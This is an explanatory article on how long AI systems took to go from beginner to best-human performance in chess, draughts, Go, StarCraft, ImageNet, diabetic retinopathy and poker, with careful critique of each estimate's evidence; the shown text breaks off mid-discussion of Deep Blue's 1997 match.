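# How long AI took to cross the human skill range: what the cross-domain compilations show

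## What does it mean for AI to cross the human range, and why time it?

People differ widely in how well they perform almost any task. In chess, a beginner loses to a club player, who loses to a grandmaster, who usually loses to the world champion. The first complete chess programs, in the 1950s, played roughly like novices, and current ones beat every living player. Programs for draughts and Go made the same progress. Several researchers have tried to work out how long artificial intelligence (AI) took to cross this range in each task, because if AI passes quickly from poor human performance to better-than-human performance, people will have little time to adjust in between.

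The span of performance on a task from a human beginner to the best human is the *human range*. Two dates mark AI's passage through it. The *entry date* is when any AI system first reached the chosen lower human level, usually that of a beginner. The *exit date* is when any AI system first surpassed the chosen upper level, usually that of the best human. The *crossing time* is the calendar time between them:

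$$\text{crossing time} = \text{exit date} - \text{entry date}$$

Suppose that in 1990 a university program becomes the first to play a card game as well as people who learned the rules a week earlier, and in 2012 a company's program becomes the first to outplay the world champion. The crossing time is 22 years. The two programs may have no code, method or author in common, because crossing time is based on the best system anyone has built by each date. If a historian later finds a program from 1984 that already played at beginner level, the crossing time becomes 28 years.

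### Before, within and beyond the range

AI Impacts, a research project that collects evidence about the future of AI, divides the history of each game into three intervals. The table in its *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) shows them most clearly, as first attempt to beginner level, beginner to superhuman, and above superhuman.

The stretch from first attempt to beginner level starts when someone writes a program that can do the task at all, and it may take almost no time. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the first complete chess program, from 1957, apparently already played at beginner strength, though Katja Grace, the page's main author, warned that none of the sources for this looked very reliable. The stretch from beginner to superhuman is the crossing time defined above, and AI Impacts estimates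 that it lasted decades in draughts, chess and Go.

Progress above the best human has no natural end in most domains. Draughts is an exception, because in 2007 a team under the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer "weakly solved" the game by finding play that guarantees either side a draw from the opening position, though a program could still get better at exploiting weak opponents' mistakes. Chess has no known ceiling, so its period of progress above the best human remains open. AI Impacts put that period at about 11 years in one place on its chess page and at least 14 in another.

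The human range can also be split at average performance. AI Impacts once invited people to find how long machines took to go from the worst human performance to the average, and from the average to superhuman. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* took up the invitation but largely turned to a different question because, on some tasks, developers had tested their programs only against experts, so nobody had recorded when the programs passed an average person.

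### Putting people and programs on one scale

Games make the comparison easy, because people and programs can play each other. Chess players summarise the results with an *Elo rating*, a number for playing strength named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The difference between two players' ratings predicts their expected score, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For players A and B with ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of A is

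$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A 100-point lead raises the higher-rated player's expected score to about 0.64, and a 400-point lead raises it to about 0.91. After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the gap between their actual and expected scores. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only among players connected by a chain of games, so rating lists for computers and people can be compared safely only if enough games link the two.

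For chess, AI Impacts took 800 as a beginner's rating and 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in May 2014, as the best human's. By the Elo formula, the beginner would score about one point against Carlsen in 160,000 games. Nobody could test that figure directly; a large Elo gap is inferred from many comparisons between players closer in rating. The same page allows a rough check on whether the rate of progress changed at the top of the human range. Programs gained about 2,100 points between 1957 and 2006, when one first passed the highest human rating, and some 650 more by 2020. That is a little over 40 points a year up to the human record and a little under 50 beyond it. The 1957 rating comes from a graph with no stated source, and the later ones from a separate computer list, so the similar rates are only suggestive.

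Many tasks have no opponent, so researchers measure performance on them with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. The best-known benchmark in image recognition is ImageNet, in which a program must name what a photograph shows. Researchers can tell whether a program's score falls within the human range only if people have taken the same test. The measured score of a stated group of people is a *human baseline*. Timing a crossing requires at least two baselines, a low one and a high one, and the dates depend on which people are tested.

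### Which people stand at the lower end?

The pages on the AI Impacts (2020) site do not all measure from the same starting skill level. The StarCraft crossing runs from a beginner to a high-level professional, while the ImageNet crossing runs from an untrained person to a trained one. A person untrained on ImageNet's categories still has a lifetime of experience looking at things, whereas a StarCraft beginner has much less relevant experience. The two durations therefore cover skill ranges of rather different width.

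Careful dating cannot settle whether the human range covers people as they are or as they would be after extensive training. The choice makes a large difference in Go. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) describes a ladder of ranks that starts at 30 kyu for a beginner, counts down to 1 kyu, then counts up through the amateur dan ranks to 7 dan, with the professional ranks above. One amateur rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, an extra stone the weaker player places before the game starts, so 30 kyu to 7 dan is about 36 stones.

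A commenter in an online discussion of AI timelines argued that AI took decades to cross the human range in Go only if that range runs from people who do not play to people who have trained for years. If everyone trained hard, the commenter guessed, the median person could reach a few amateur dan, leaving something like ten handicap stones between an unusually bad human and the best one. The commenter also guessed that, near the strength of DeepMind's program AlphaZero, doubling the size of the neural network was worth about one stone, so gaining ten stones would take a network about a thousand times larger. How many years that takes depends on how quickly developers raise their spending, and the commenter attributed the sudden finish in Go mostly to a sudden rise in effort. The commenter expected investment in general-purpose AI to be high well before the system reached an average human's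 level, leaving less room for such a jump.

The commenter made clear that those numbers are guesses. They would be hard to replace with data, because nobody has trained a random sample of adults in Go for ten years. Records exist for people as they are, so the compilations have a good practical reason to use those. For paid work, though, a range based on trained people often fits better, since employers compare a machine with somebody who has learned the job.

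The choice of starting level can affect the measured crossing time more than anything else. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), Scott Alexander recalled his earlier account of progress in Go. In 1997 the best program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start, and in March 2016 a program beat the champion Lee Sedol. The climb took about twenty years from the 1997 win, but six months from September 2015, when no program had yet beaten any professional in a fair game.

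### Years for the field, hours for one program

People confuse the time one program takes to train with the time AI research took to cross the human range, usually because of AlphaZero. Its developers gave it only the rules of a game, and it improved by playing against itself. Training took nine hours for chess and 13 days for Go, according to Popular Science's *When it comes to board games, humans don't stand a chance* (2018). In that time, the program went from random moves, through every level of human skill, to playing better than any human.

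AlphaZero's nine hours are its training time, not the time AI took to cross the human range in chess. That crossing began some sixty years earlier, with the programs of the 1950s, and ended before AlphaZero existed. Murray Campbell, a research scientist at IBM, told Popular Science that it took "decades of work on these games" to outplay people. The nine-hour figure does not account for that earlier work or for the hardware available to AlphaZero's developers, though AlphaZero depended on both.

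The two clocks can still coincide. If one system learned, in a single run, a task that no earlier program had managed even at beginner level, its entry and exit dates would fall in the same week. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, does not count AlphaZero's hours of self-play as a quick crossing, for the reason just given, but concedes in a footnote that this leap might be the better guide to how fast a transformative system would move through the human range.

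### Two pictures of the scale of intelligence

People began to care about these durations because of an argument about where humans sit on an absolute scale of intelligence. *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, calls the everyday scale, which runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein, parochial. On the scale he thought relevant to AI, mouse, chimp, village idiot and Einstein all sit close together near the left edge, and the line continues far to the right. He reasoned that Einstein and the village idiot share a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and differ at most by small adjustments, whereas a chimpanzee's brain differs from both by far more. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who saw the diagram in 2006, told him that Einstein belonged far off to the right.

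The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up Yudkowsky's comparison in his book *Superintelligence*, as Miles Brundage noted in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015). In the talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015), Bostrom argued that AI would cross the human range quickly. It would need many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach that of a chimpanzee and more again to reach that of the village idiot, but would pass the physicist Ed Witten moments later.

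In his *Superintelligence FAQ*, Alexander illustrated a slow crossing with a made-up scale on which the village idiot scores 60 and Einstein 200. If computers gain two points a year, they take seventy years to get from one to the other, a scenario he called gradual and manageable. Tom Davidson's report on AI takeoff for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, also estimates the time between two levels of ability, but defines them differently. He measured the calendar years from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them, and his simulations gave a median of about three years. He admitted that the 20% was fairly arbitrary. A few one-off successes such as driving could be enough to reach 5%, and at 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

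The record in games is evidence against a quick crossing. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* points out that in draughts, chess and Go, AI took years to decades to go from weak human play to surpassing the best players. It also suggests that in many fields the median practitioner is much closer to a beginner than to the world's best. Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument very convincing until he saw data Grace had collected, which showed chess programs improving gradually over about fifty years.

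A commenter under the forum post replied that a few decades are still a tiny amount of time, historically speaking. That is true, and it supports a weak form of the claim, since any crossing so far has been brief compared with the hundreds of millions of years of animal brain evolution. But it gives little support to Bostrom's "moments later". Bostrom also puts the long wait before AI reaches the level of the village idiot, whereas in chess AI seems to have spent negligible time below beginner level and nearly all the years within the human range.

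Alexander offered one explanation that would preserve the view that the human range is narrow. Mice do not play chess, and the worst human players may be about as bad as possible, so the scale has hardly any room below beginners. He suggested that human brains may handle chess as inefficiently as a powerful computer would do sums if its owner had to build a calculator inside a video game. He then doubted this explanation, because driving relies on vision and movement, which brains handle natively, yet self-driving cars in 2017 seemed to him stuck between the worst human drivers and the best. He ended by considering whether humans really do vary enormously. He noted that this would be uncomfortable, because if evolution stretched the scale that far in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists.

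AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* instead challenges the anatomical premise that similar brains imply little effort separates a mediocre mind from a great one. It distinguishes performance from *development effort*, the difficulty of building a machine that performs at a given level. Harmful mutations enter the human population in every generation, so people would differ in ability whether or not better minds were easy to build. Likewise, breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse without showing that the machine was easy to design. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person's brain may have much the same architecture as a healthy one, yet nobody would expect an AI at that level to reach ordinary human ability quickly. By this reasoning, similar anatomy cannot show that the crossing will be quick, nor can the wide spread of human ability show that it will be slow.

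That leaves the observed crossings as the more direct evidence. Both camps can accept every date but disagree about how much we can learn about a general system from a program built for one game. AI Impacts acknowledged that most of its well-documented cases were board games and that general intelligence might behave differently, for example because training might matter less to it than to chess.

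## Who has compiled crossing times, and what did they find?

Most of the crossing times quoted for whole domains come from a small set of pages published by AI Impacts. Around 2000, specialists in computer games had already written surveys that rated the best programs against human players, game by game, but they left out the dates needed to calculate crossing times.

### Surveys that graded programs by strength

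Schaeffer's *A Gamut of Games* (2001) compared the game programs of the day with the best human players. He judged that computers were better than everyone at draughts, Othello and Scrabble, competitive with the world champion at backgammon and chess, and still behind the best players at bridge, Go and poker. He reported that his team's draughts program, Chinook, was rated 200 points above the highest-rated human when it retired in 1997. By the Elo formula, it could expect to score about 76% against that player.

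Schaeffer gave a duration only for chess. He put the time to beat the world champion at "almost 50 years", counting from the early days of AI research, around Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on chess programming, to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. AI Impacts later got 49 years for chess, but the figures agree only by coincidence, because Schaeffer's count starts before any program could play a full game and ends with a six-game match that he considered too short to show who was the better player.

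A second survey, *Games Solved* (van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck, 2002), examines which features of a game decide whether a computer can solve it, meaning work out the result of perfect play. It concludes that the size of the search a program must carry out matters more than the number of legal positions. Hsu's (2013) lecture slides on the survey, *Games solved*, list about 10²¹ positions and a search tree of about 10³¹ end points for draughts, about 10⁴⁶ and 10¹²³ for chess, and about 10¹⁷² and 10³⁶⁰ for Go. Müller's (2023) update of the survey, *Solution Methods for Two Player Games*, groups the solved games by method. Both surveys concern solving games, not how long programs took to cross the human skill range.

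Two forecasts come closest to crossing times in this tradition. In 1990 the game researcher Victor Allis and colleagues predicted how strong programs would be in 2000, and a decade later a second forecast did the same for 2010. Both used five grades: "amateur", "grand master" (beats most human players), "world champion" (equals the best human), "over champion" (definitely better than the best human) and "solved". Schaeffer's article appeared in 2001, between the two forecast years, so the three can be compared.

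| Game | 1990 forecast for 2000 | Schaeffer in 2001 | 2000 forecast for 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts (8×8) | Over champion | Better than all humans | Solved |
| Othello | Over champion | Better than all humans | Solved |
| Scrabble | Over champion | Better than all humans | Over champion |
| Backgammon | Over champion | On a par with the best, possibly better | Over champion |
| Chess | World champion | Competitive with the champion | Over champion |
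| Bridge | Grand master | World-class card play, weaker bidding | Grand master |
| Shogi | Not listed | Master level | Grand master |
| Go (19×19) | Amateur | About 8 kyu in most experts' view | Amateur |

Grades like these can place an exit date between two surveys, but they can't give a crossing time because nobody asked when a program had first played like a beginner. They also record what specialists expected before they knew the outcome. Schaeffer thought that a Go program of world-championship standard would take many decades, but one beat the top-ranked player sixteen years later.

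The table of game-playing AI in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* grades AI's level in each game and briefly describes the landmark programs, but it doesn't give the date AI entered the human range or the time it took to cross it. Grace's 2013 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, came closer to measuring crossing times. It tracked improvement in several kinds of algorithm and included a graph of the strength of Go programs by year. Marking human levels on such a graph gives a crossing time, and Grace used it for that in 2020. Her estimates came from a Go wiki and from David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go. The early data are weak, and Fotland warned that the old figures were poor because programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings.

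### The AI Impacts collection

In October 2020 AI Impacts published five pages estimating crossing times for chess, English draughts, Go, the video game StarCraft and image classification. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, also for AI Impacts, gives a sixth estimate, for the automated diagnosis of an eye disease. The table gives the durations as the researchers stated them.

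| Domain | Entry | Exit | Stated duration (years) | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 | Entry from a graph without sources; exit from a computer rating list |
| English draughts | About 1956, before 1961 | 1994 | About 38, at least 33 | Mostly Wikipedia, with discrepancies; exit from six drawn games |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 | Entry from informed guesses; exit from recorded matches |
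| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 21 | Entry from private conversations; exit from matches against one strong professional |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | Published error rates; human levels from five volunteers and one annotator |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1996 | Late 2016 | "Around ten" | Published test results on different sets of images; the dates are twenty years apart |

The six durations as reported range from 3 to 49 years, with a median of 25.5. Two of them need adjusting. The dates for diabetic retinopathy give 20 years. Go is a *censored duration*, meaning that its crossing time is known only to be at least some value, here 30 years, because nobody recorded the start. It cannot exceed 49 years, since the first Go program dates from 1968. With these adjustments, the median is between 25.5 and 29.5 years.

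That estimate is less precise than it sounds, because it rests on only six domains. If the six were a random draw from all the tasks on which AI has crossed the human range, the chance that all of them lie on the same side of the true median would be 2 × (½)⁶, or 1 in 32. We could then be about 97% confident that the true median lies between the shortest and longest cases, 3 and 49 years. Dropping those two cases narrows the interval to roughly 20 to 38 years (the upper end is higher if Go took more than 38) but lowers the confidence to 78%.

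The six cases are also not a random sample. Four are games, which leave good records. The three longest crossings were in the classic board games, and the shortest was in an image task where the human range runs only from an untrained person to a trained one. The median for the four games alone is at least 34 years, while the two cases of recognising things in pictures took 3 and 20 years. The collection supports the conclusion that several well-known crossings took decades and at least one took a few years, but it doesn't establish a typical duration for AI in general.

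AI Impacts seems to have taken the comparison no further. Its page meant to draw the cases together, *Range of human performance*, was still marked as a stub in May 2026 and had not been modified since October 2022. It consists of links to the essay on the range of human intelligence and to five of the six cases, leaving out ImageNet, the case with the short crossing time.

### ImageNet: one set of scores, several answers

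ImageNet has the best machine data in the collection because, starting in 2010, the organisers of an annual contest tested every entrant on the same images. They measured *top-5 error*, the share of photographs for which none of a program's five guesses, chosen from a thousand categories, was right.

Nobody does the ImageNet task for a living, so Korzekwa, the researcher behind AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), had to improvise a human baseline. He and four friends took the test through an interface built by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. They scored between 74% and 89% correct, and he used their median score, 81%, as the beginner level. Korzekwa noted that the five were not a random sample, that they took the test under differing conditions, and that their scores partly reflected patience because there was no time limit.

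The upper level is one person's score. Olga Russakovsky and colleagues, who ran the contest, had two people learn many of the categories by labelling a few hundred practice images. The better of the two then labelled 1,500 test images with an error rate of 5.1%. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the contest with an error of 15.3%, which beat the volunteers' median error of 19%. In 2015 a network from Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reached about 4.5%, so the crossing took three years.

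The 2015 exit date holds for this annotator. The annotator was tested on only 1,500 images, so the 5.1% error rate has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, and a machine with a 4.5% error rate could have been ahead by luck. But in December 2015 Microsoft reported a second result, an error rate of 3.6%, and that 1.5-point gap is wider than sampling error would plausibly produce. A more talented or better-trained person might have moved the date, and nobody knows how good a human could get at ImageNet with years of practice.

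The lower end is much less certain. If the weakest of the five volunteers, with an error rate of 26%, had represented beginners, AI would have entered the range in 2011, when the winning program's error rate was also about 26%. If the best volunteer, with 11%, had represented them, AlexNet would have fallen short and AI would have entered the range in 2013 or 2014.

Asher Ellis's *AI Performance on Human Tasks* covers the same contest but sets different thresholds. It puts beginner level at about twice the human error rate, which programs reached in 2013. It dates average human performance to 2015 and superhuman performance, at half the human error rate, to 2017.

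| Lower level | Upper level | Entry | Exit | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median volunteer (19% error) | Trained annotator (5.1%) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |
| Weakest volunteer (26%) | Trained annotator (5.1%) | 2011 | 2015 | 4 |
| Twice the annotator's error | Trained annotator (5.1%) | 2013 | 2015 | 2 |
| Twice the annotator's error | Half the annotator's error | 2013 | 2017 | 4 |
| Weakest volunteer (26%) | Half the annotator's error | 2011 | 2017 | 6 |

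AI Impacts used the first pair of levels, and Ellis used the third and fourth. The other two rows combine their choices. Every row uses the same machines and published scores, but the crossing times range from two to six years.

The two compilations also label the annotator's 5.1% differently. AI Impacts treats it as the top of the human range and counts passing it as "superhuman" in its table of durations. Ellis treats it as average human performance. "Average" is a poor description, because the annotator was trained, was the better of two, and outscored every one of Korzekwa's volunteers by a wide margin. "Superhuman" is generous too, because the comparison is with one annotator who had practiced on a few hundred images.

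The ImageNet crossing also measured a rather narrow skill. Ellis reports that when the Microsoft researchers compared mistakes, people mostly went wrong on fine distinctions, such as breeds of dog, or because they did not know a category existed, while the program failed on images that needed context or abstract understanding. A large part of the human range on ImageNet is therefore knowledge of a list of categories, which a person can learn with practice and a network learns from its training images. A commenter under Ellis's post added that people had labelled the images, some of them wrongly (Ellis cites a figure of about 6%), so a perfect score means agreeing with human labellers. The commenter argued that showing a machine sees better than people would require images that people find hard and whose true content is known independently.

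Even six years is a small fraction of the time that chess or draughts took, so the crossing was still short. But whether it took two years or six depends on five volunteers and the choice of labels.

### StarCraft: a win over one professional

StarCraft is a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, with much of the map hidden. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, estimated that AI took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level. He dated the start to 1998, the year the game came out. He could not use the game's built-in opponent as evidence because it could see information hidden from a human player. Instead, he relied on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs for tournaments. They gave him the impression that, since the 1998 expansion Brood War, it had been possible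 to write a program that beat a recent learner without such cheating. He called this uncertain.

The exit date is December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar won all five games against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional who seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship standings. AlphaStar played StarCraft II, whereas the entry date comes from the original StarCraft.

In his summary, Korzekwa writes of a "high professional human level", and he does not claim that AlphaStar was better than MaNa overall. But his table of durations labels the interval "Beginner to superhuman", so anyone who copies the row without the text will overstate his claim.

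His earlier analysis of the matches gives good reason to prefer the weaker one. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) examines complaints that AlphaStar had won by speed. DeepMind had limited how fast AlphaStar could act, and on average it was slower than its opponent. In its second game against MaNa, it made 180 actions a minute to his 270, and its fastest five seconds ran at a rate of 495 a minute to his 615. But MaNa peaked early in the game while switching rapidly between groups of units, which had almost no effect, whereas AlphaStar peaked in battle, where each command was precise and useful.

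Korzekwa then went through 15 recorded games between human professionals. In combat they usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute, and he could not confidently find anyone above 400 to 450 after excluding commands unrelated to the fighting. One human winner needed only 215. In every game AlphaStar won against MaNa, its peak was at least about 500. Korzekwa concluded that this speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the result, though he acknowledged that judging which actions counted as combat was subjective and that he was not an expert player.

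The program also received a list of units and their properties instead of a screen, and in the December games it could take in every visible part of the map at once. In January 2019 MaNa won a live game against a version that had to move its view around as a person does, after finding a weakness in how it managed its units. This version had trained for less time than the ones that beat him, so its defeat might reflect the new restriction, the shorter training, or a flaw that the earlier versions also had. Korzekwa leaned towards the first two explanations but could not rule out the third.

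From July 2019, DeepMind entered AlphaStar anonymously in the game's public European league, with a restricted view and a lower speed limit. The accounts that players identified as AlphaStar won 90 to 95% of their games early on and reached Grandmaster, a rank for the top 200 players in a region. Korzekwa judged these versions "capable, but not superhuman". Given their rating, he doubted they would have been favourites in a rematch against Dario "TLO" Wünsch, the other professional AlphaStar had beaten in December 2018. Wünsch had lost those games while playing an army other than his usual one of the game's three.

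If the exit date requires a program that beats the best humans at human speed, then by Korzekwa's evidence AI had not yet left the human range in September 2019, and the StarCraft crossing time is known only to be more than 20 years. If speed counts as part of playing well, the December matches put a program at a high professional level, though a match against one opponent ranked around 13th is weak evidence about how it would do against the very best. A sensible reading of the row would be "about twenty years to the level of a strong professional, with help from superhuman speed".

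Work was not steady over those years, either. DeepMind and Blizzard, the game's publisher, announced their project in November 2016, and AlphaStar beat MaNa 25 months later. Hobbyists wrote programs before that, but the last part of the crossing depended on a large, well-funded effort that took up only about a tenth of the interval. A commenter on Ellis's post asked whether such estimates should account for the computing power available at each date. The AI Impacts durations are not adjusted for this.

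### Diabetic retinopathy: a start near the top

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the back of the eye, and doctors diagnose it from photographs. *Sensitivity* is the percentage of diseased cases a reader of these photographs detects, and *specificity* is the percentage of healthy cases the reader correctly clears. A reader can raise one at the expense of the other by being more or less suspicious, so a fair comparison needs both.

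Johnson set the expert level by averaging 14 ophthalmologists from several studies, who reached 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity when other researchers checked them against the pooled opinion of an expert panel. The top of the human range is therefore the average specialist, whereas in chess and Go, AI Impacts looked for the best player alive.

The earliest algorithm Johnson could find dates from 1996 and had 88.4% sensitivity and 83.5% specificity. It caught more disease than the average specialist but also raised more false alarms, and she described its performance as just below expert level. She then looked for the first system that beat the experts on both measures. The systems she considered appear below. For comparison, each also has an added score equal to sensitivity plus specificity minus 100, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 100.

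| Reader | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First algorithm, 1996 | 88.4 | 83.5 | 72 |
| System of 2007 | 86.2 | 76.8 | 63 |
| System of 2013 | 96.8 | 59.4 | 56 |
| Another team's system, 2016 | 93.8 | 72.2 | 66 |
| Google, late 2016 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 91 |
| Average of 14 ophthalmologists | 82 | 95 | 77 |

The combined score falls after 1996 and stays lower until Google's result. These scores come from different tests, so they can't be used to trace progress over those twenty years, and the drop doesn't necessarily mean the field went backwards. The teams used different collections of photographs, and they did not all look for the same thing. The 2007 system separated any disease from none, while the 2013 system looked for disease serious enough to refer to a specialist.

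Google's result offers a firmer comparison because the algorithm and eight ophthalmologists judged the same images, and the algorithm performed on a par with the doctors. The figures Johnson quotes still fall slightly short of her own criterion, since the algorithm's 93.4% specificity is below the experts' 95%. But that gap depends on where the engineers set the threshold, and a different setting could trade some of the 97.5% sensitivity for fewer false alarms. The evidence supports "on a par with specialists by late 2016" well, and Johnson's phrase "slightly superhuman" is reasonable when the comparison is with the average specialist.

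Johnson wrote that AI took "around ten years" to go from just below expert level to slightly above it, but the dates she gives, 1996 and late 2016, are 20 years apart. She gives no intermediate date that would support ten years, so 20 is the better figure unless someone supplies one.

This case also has no beginner baseline, because neither Johnson nor the studies she used tested anyone untrained in reading these photographs. The earliest known system was already far up the scale. If nobody built a cruder one before 1996, AI entered the human range that year close to the specialists' level and took the next two decades to cover the short distance that remained. The 49 years for chess cover a climb of about 2,100 rating points, so the two durations hardly measure the same thing, though a table puts them in one column.

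### Poker, and the tasks that resisted dating

Ellis set out to extend the collection to poker, image classification, text summarisation, visual art and human-like dexterity. For poker he chose limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet. Using AI Impacts' table of intervals, he found that AI took more than 14 years to go from the first attempt, before 1983, to above-average play in 1997, and another 18 years to reach superhuman play in 2015.

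The first attempt was ORAC, a program by the professional player Mike Caro. Ellis judged it probably better than a first-time player and worse than the top professionals. Its reputation rests on Caro's own account of private matches. Schaeffer noted that nobody had documented the program properly or reproduced its results, and thought it highly unlikely to have been as good as those matches suggested. He added that commercial poker programs were still no better than intermediate in 2001. Loki, which researchers at the University of Alberta built in 1997, marks above-average play in Ellis's table. That rating is plausible, because four years later Schaeffer, a member of the Alberta group, rated the group's program Poki as a strong intermediate at best.

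The end date, 2015, is for Cepheus, another Alberta program, which Ellis calls unbeatable because its developers had essentially solved the two-player form of the game. Solving the game is a much higher bar than outplaying the best humans. Ellis also reports that Polaris, an Alberta program developed in 2007, had already become the first to defeat a group of professionals by a statistically meaningful margin. If Polaris marks the exit from the human range, the second interval shrinks from 18 years to about ten.

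Ellis split the range at above-average play, so neither of his intervals covers the full crossing from beginner to best human. If ORAC was at least at beginner level in 1983, that crossing took roughly 24 years to Polaris or 32 to Cepheus, which would put limit hold'em between StarCraft and draughts. The 1983 starting point depends entirely on Caro's word. Programs took longer in no-limit hold'em, where players choose their bets freely. Professionals won more chips than Carnegie Mellon University's Claudico in 2015, though Ellis counts the match as a statistical tie, and its successor Libratus beat four professionals decisively in 2017.

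Poker is a clear example of testing AI only against experts, a practice that helped turn Ellis away from durations. Such testing tends to give a good date for when AI left the human range but no date for when it entered.

His other reason was that in several areas human and machine work differed in kind. Text summarisation is the clearest example. The early systems, beginning with one from IBM in 1958, copied out important sentences, while later ones wrote new sentences. Ellis's table gives a crossing time of 14 years, from beginner level at copying sentences in 2005 to average level at writing them in 2019. No single measure covers both tasks, and a program that copies sentences well is not a weak version of one that writes them. The average grade is also doubtful, because Ellis cites a 2019 study in which 8 to 30% of machine-written summaries, depending on the system, contradicted the original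 text.

In visual art, Ellis put the time from first attempt to above average at more than 41 years, from before 1973 to 2014, and from above average to superhuman at 7 years, ending with OpenAI's image generator DALL-E in 2021. He wrote, however, that comparing AI with human artists was difficult because a person had always taken part in making the pictures. The first interval begins with AARON, a drawing program whose styles the artist Harold Cohen coded by hand, and the second begins with networks that learn from existing images. No panel of judges scored beginners, professional artists and machines by the same standard at any of these dates. The durations are based on when striking programs appeared, and the superhuman rating for DALL-E is Ellis's opinion.

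For dexterity he cited robots that could catch a ball, fold laundry or turn a Rubik's cube in one hand, each good at a few things but far behind people at handling objects in general. He dated the first attempt to before 1972 but entered "Unknown" for the year robots reached beginner level and for the duration.

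## How are the start and end dates of a crossing fixed?

Because the start and end dates of a crossing are rarely recorded, researchers infer them from four kinds of evidence: exhibition matches, ratings that programs earned in human tournaments, lists that rate programs mainly by their games against each other, and developers' recollections or guesses.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
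|---|---|---|
| Exhibition match | A program beat a particular person on a particular occasion | Few games, and the organisers choose the opponent |
| Tournament rating | A program's strength on the same scale as many people | Early programs entered few events, and national scales differ |
| Rating list of programs | Precise differences between programs, from thousands of games | Only a weak link to human ratings |
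| Developers' recollections | A rough level for years without other records | Nobody can check them against games |

The opponent matters as much as the score in an exhibition match. In September 1988 HiTech, a chess machine from Carnegie Mellon University, beat Arnold Denker 3½–½, the first time a machine had won a match against a grandmaster. But players keep the grandmaster title for life, and Denker was well past his peak. His rating of 2410 was close to HiTech's 2407, so the match showed that HiTech could beat a strong master, but not that it could beat a grandmaster in his prime.

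Several matches against one person give more information. In 1968 the international master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the day, 3½–1½. He beat Cray Blitz 4–0 in 1984 but lost 4–0 to Deep Thought in December 1989. The best programs therefore probably passed him between 1984 and 1989.

Levy's 1984 win also shows that a program's tournament rating can overstate its strength. Cray Blitz had earned a rating of 2258 in human tournaments in 1981, about 60 points below Levy's 1978 rating. By the Elo formula, it should have scored about 1.6 points in four games against him, but it scored none. That could be bad luck, but Levy knew how to exploit programs' weaknesses, while most tournament players had little practice against computers.

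### When did chess programs reach beginner strength?

AI Impacts' start date for chess, 1957, comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *ROBOT*, Moravec (1998) described the chart as rising from "800 (infant) in 1956", a year earlier than the date AI Impacts read from it. The 800 rating is almost certainly an estimate, because chess programs did not yet play in rated tournaments. According to *MacHack Attack*, a history of the program Mac Hack, a computer first entered a regular human tournament in January 1967.

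AI Impacts also found a 2002 chart by L. Stephen Coles that puts some machine above 1000 in about 1950. It preferred Moravec's figure partly because he seemed more reliable and partly to err on the side of a narrow human range. Moravec's later date is also easier to believe, since the first complete chess program seems to date from about 1957. A start around then has some independent support too, since a computer at Los Alamos beat a novice in 23 moves in 1956, though under simplified rules.

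Mac Hack, written by the MIT student Richard Greenblatt, gives the first tournament evidence. In its first event it drew one game and lost four, for a provisional rating of 1239. Later accounts of its strength differ:

- The Computer History Museum's *Greenblatt, Richard oral history* (2005) carries a catalogue note giving a rating of 1400.
- Greenblatt himself believed the official rating was 1523, according to a history of computer chess that Schaeffer wrote for ChessBase.
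- An article in Communications of the ACM put it at around 1600.

Some of this spread is real, because the program improved. A rating of 1529 at the end of 1968 fits Greenblatt's memory well. The disagreement hardly affects the entry date, though. Even at 1239, Mac Hack would be expected to score about 93% against a player rated 800, so programs had passed beginner strength by January 1967 at the latest. The disagreement would matter much more if the lower threshold were the average tournament player, at around 1500, since some accounts put Mac Hack below that level and others above it.

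### What did Deep Blue's win prove?

Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in May 1997 is the best-known candidate for the exit date. It won by 3½ points to 2½. Running the Elo formula backwards turns that score into a rating difference. If a player takes a share $s$ of the points, the implied lead is

$$d = 400 \log_{10}\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Deep Blue took 3.5 of 6 points, so $s$ is about 0.583 and the implied lead is about 58 points.

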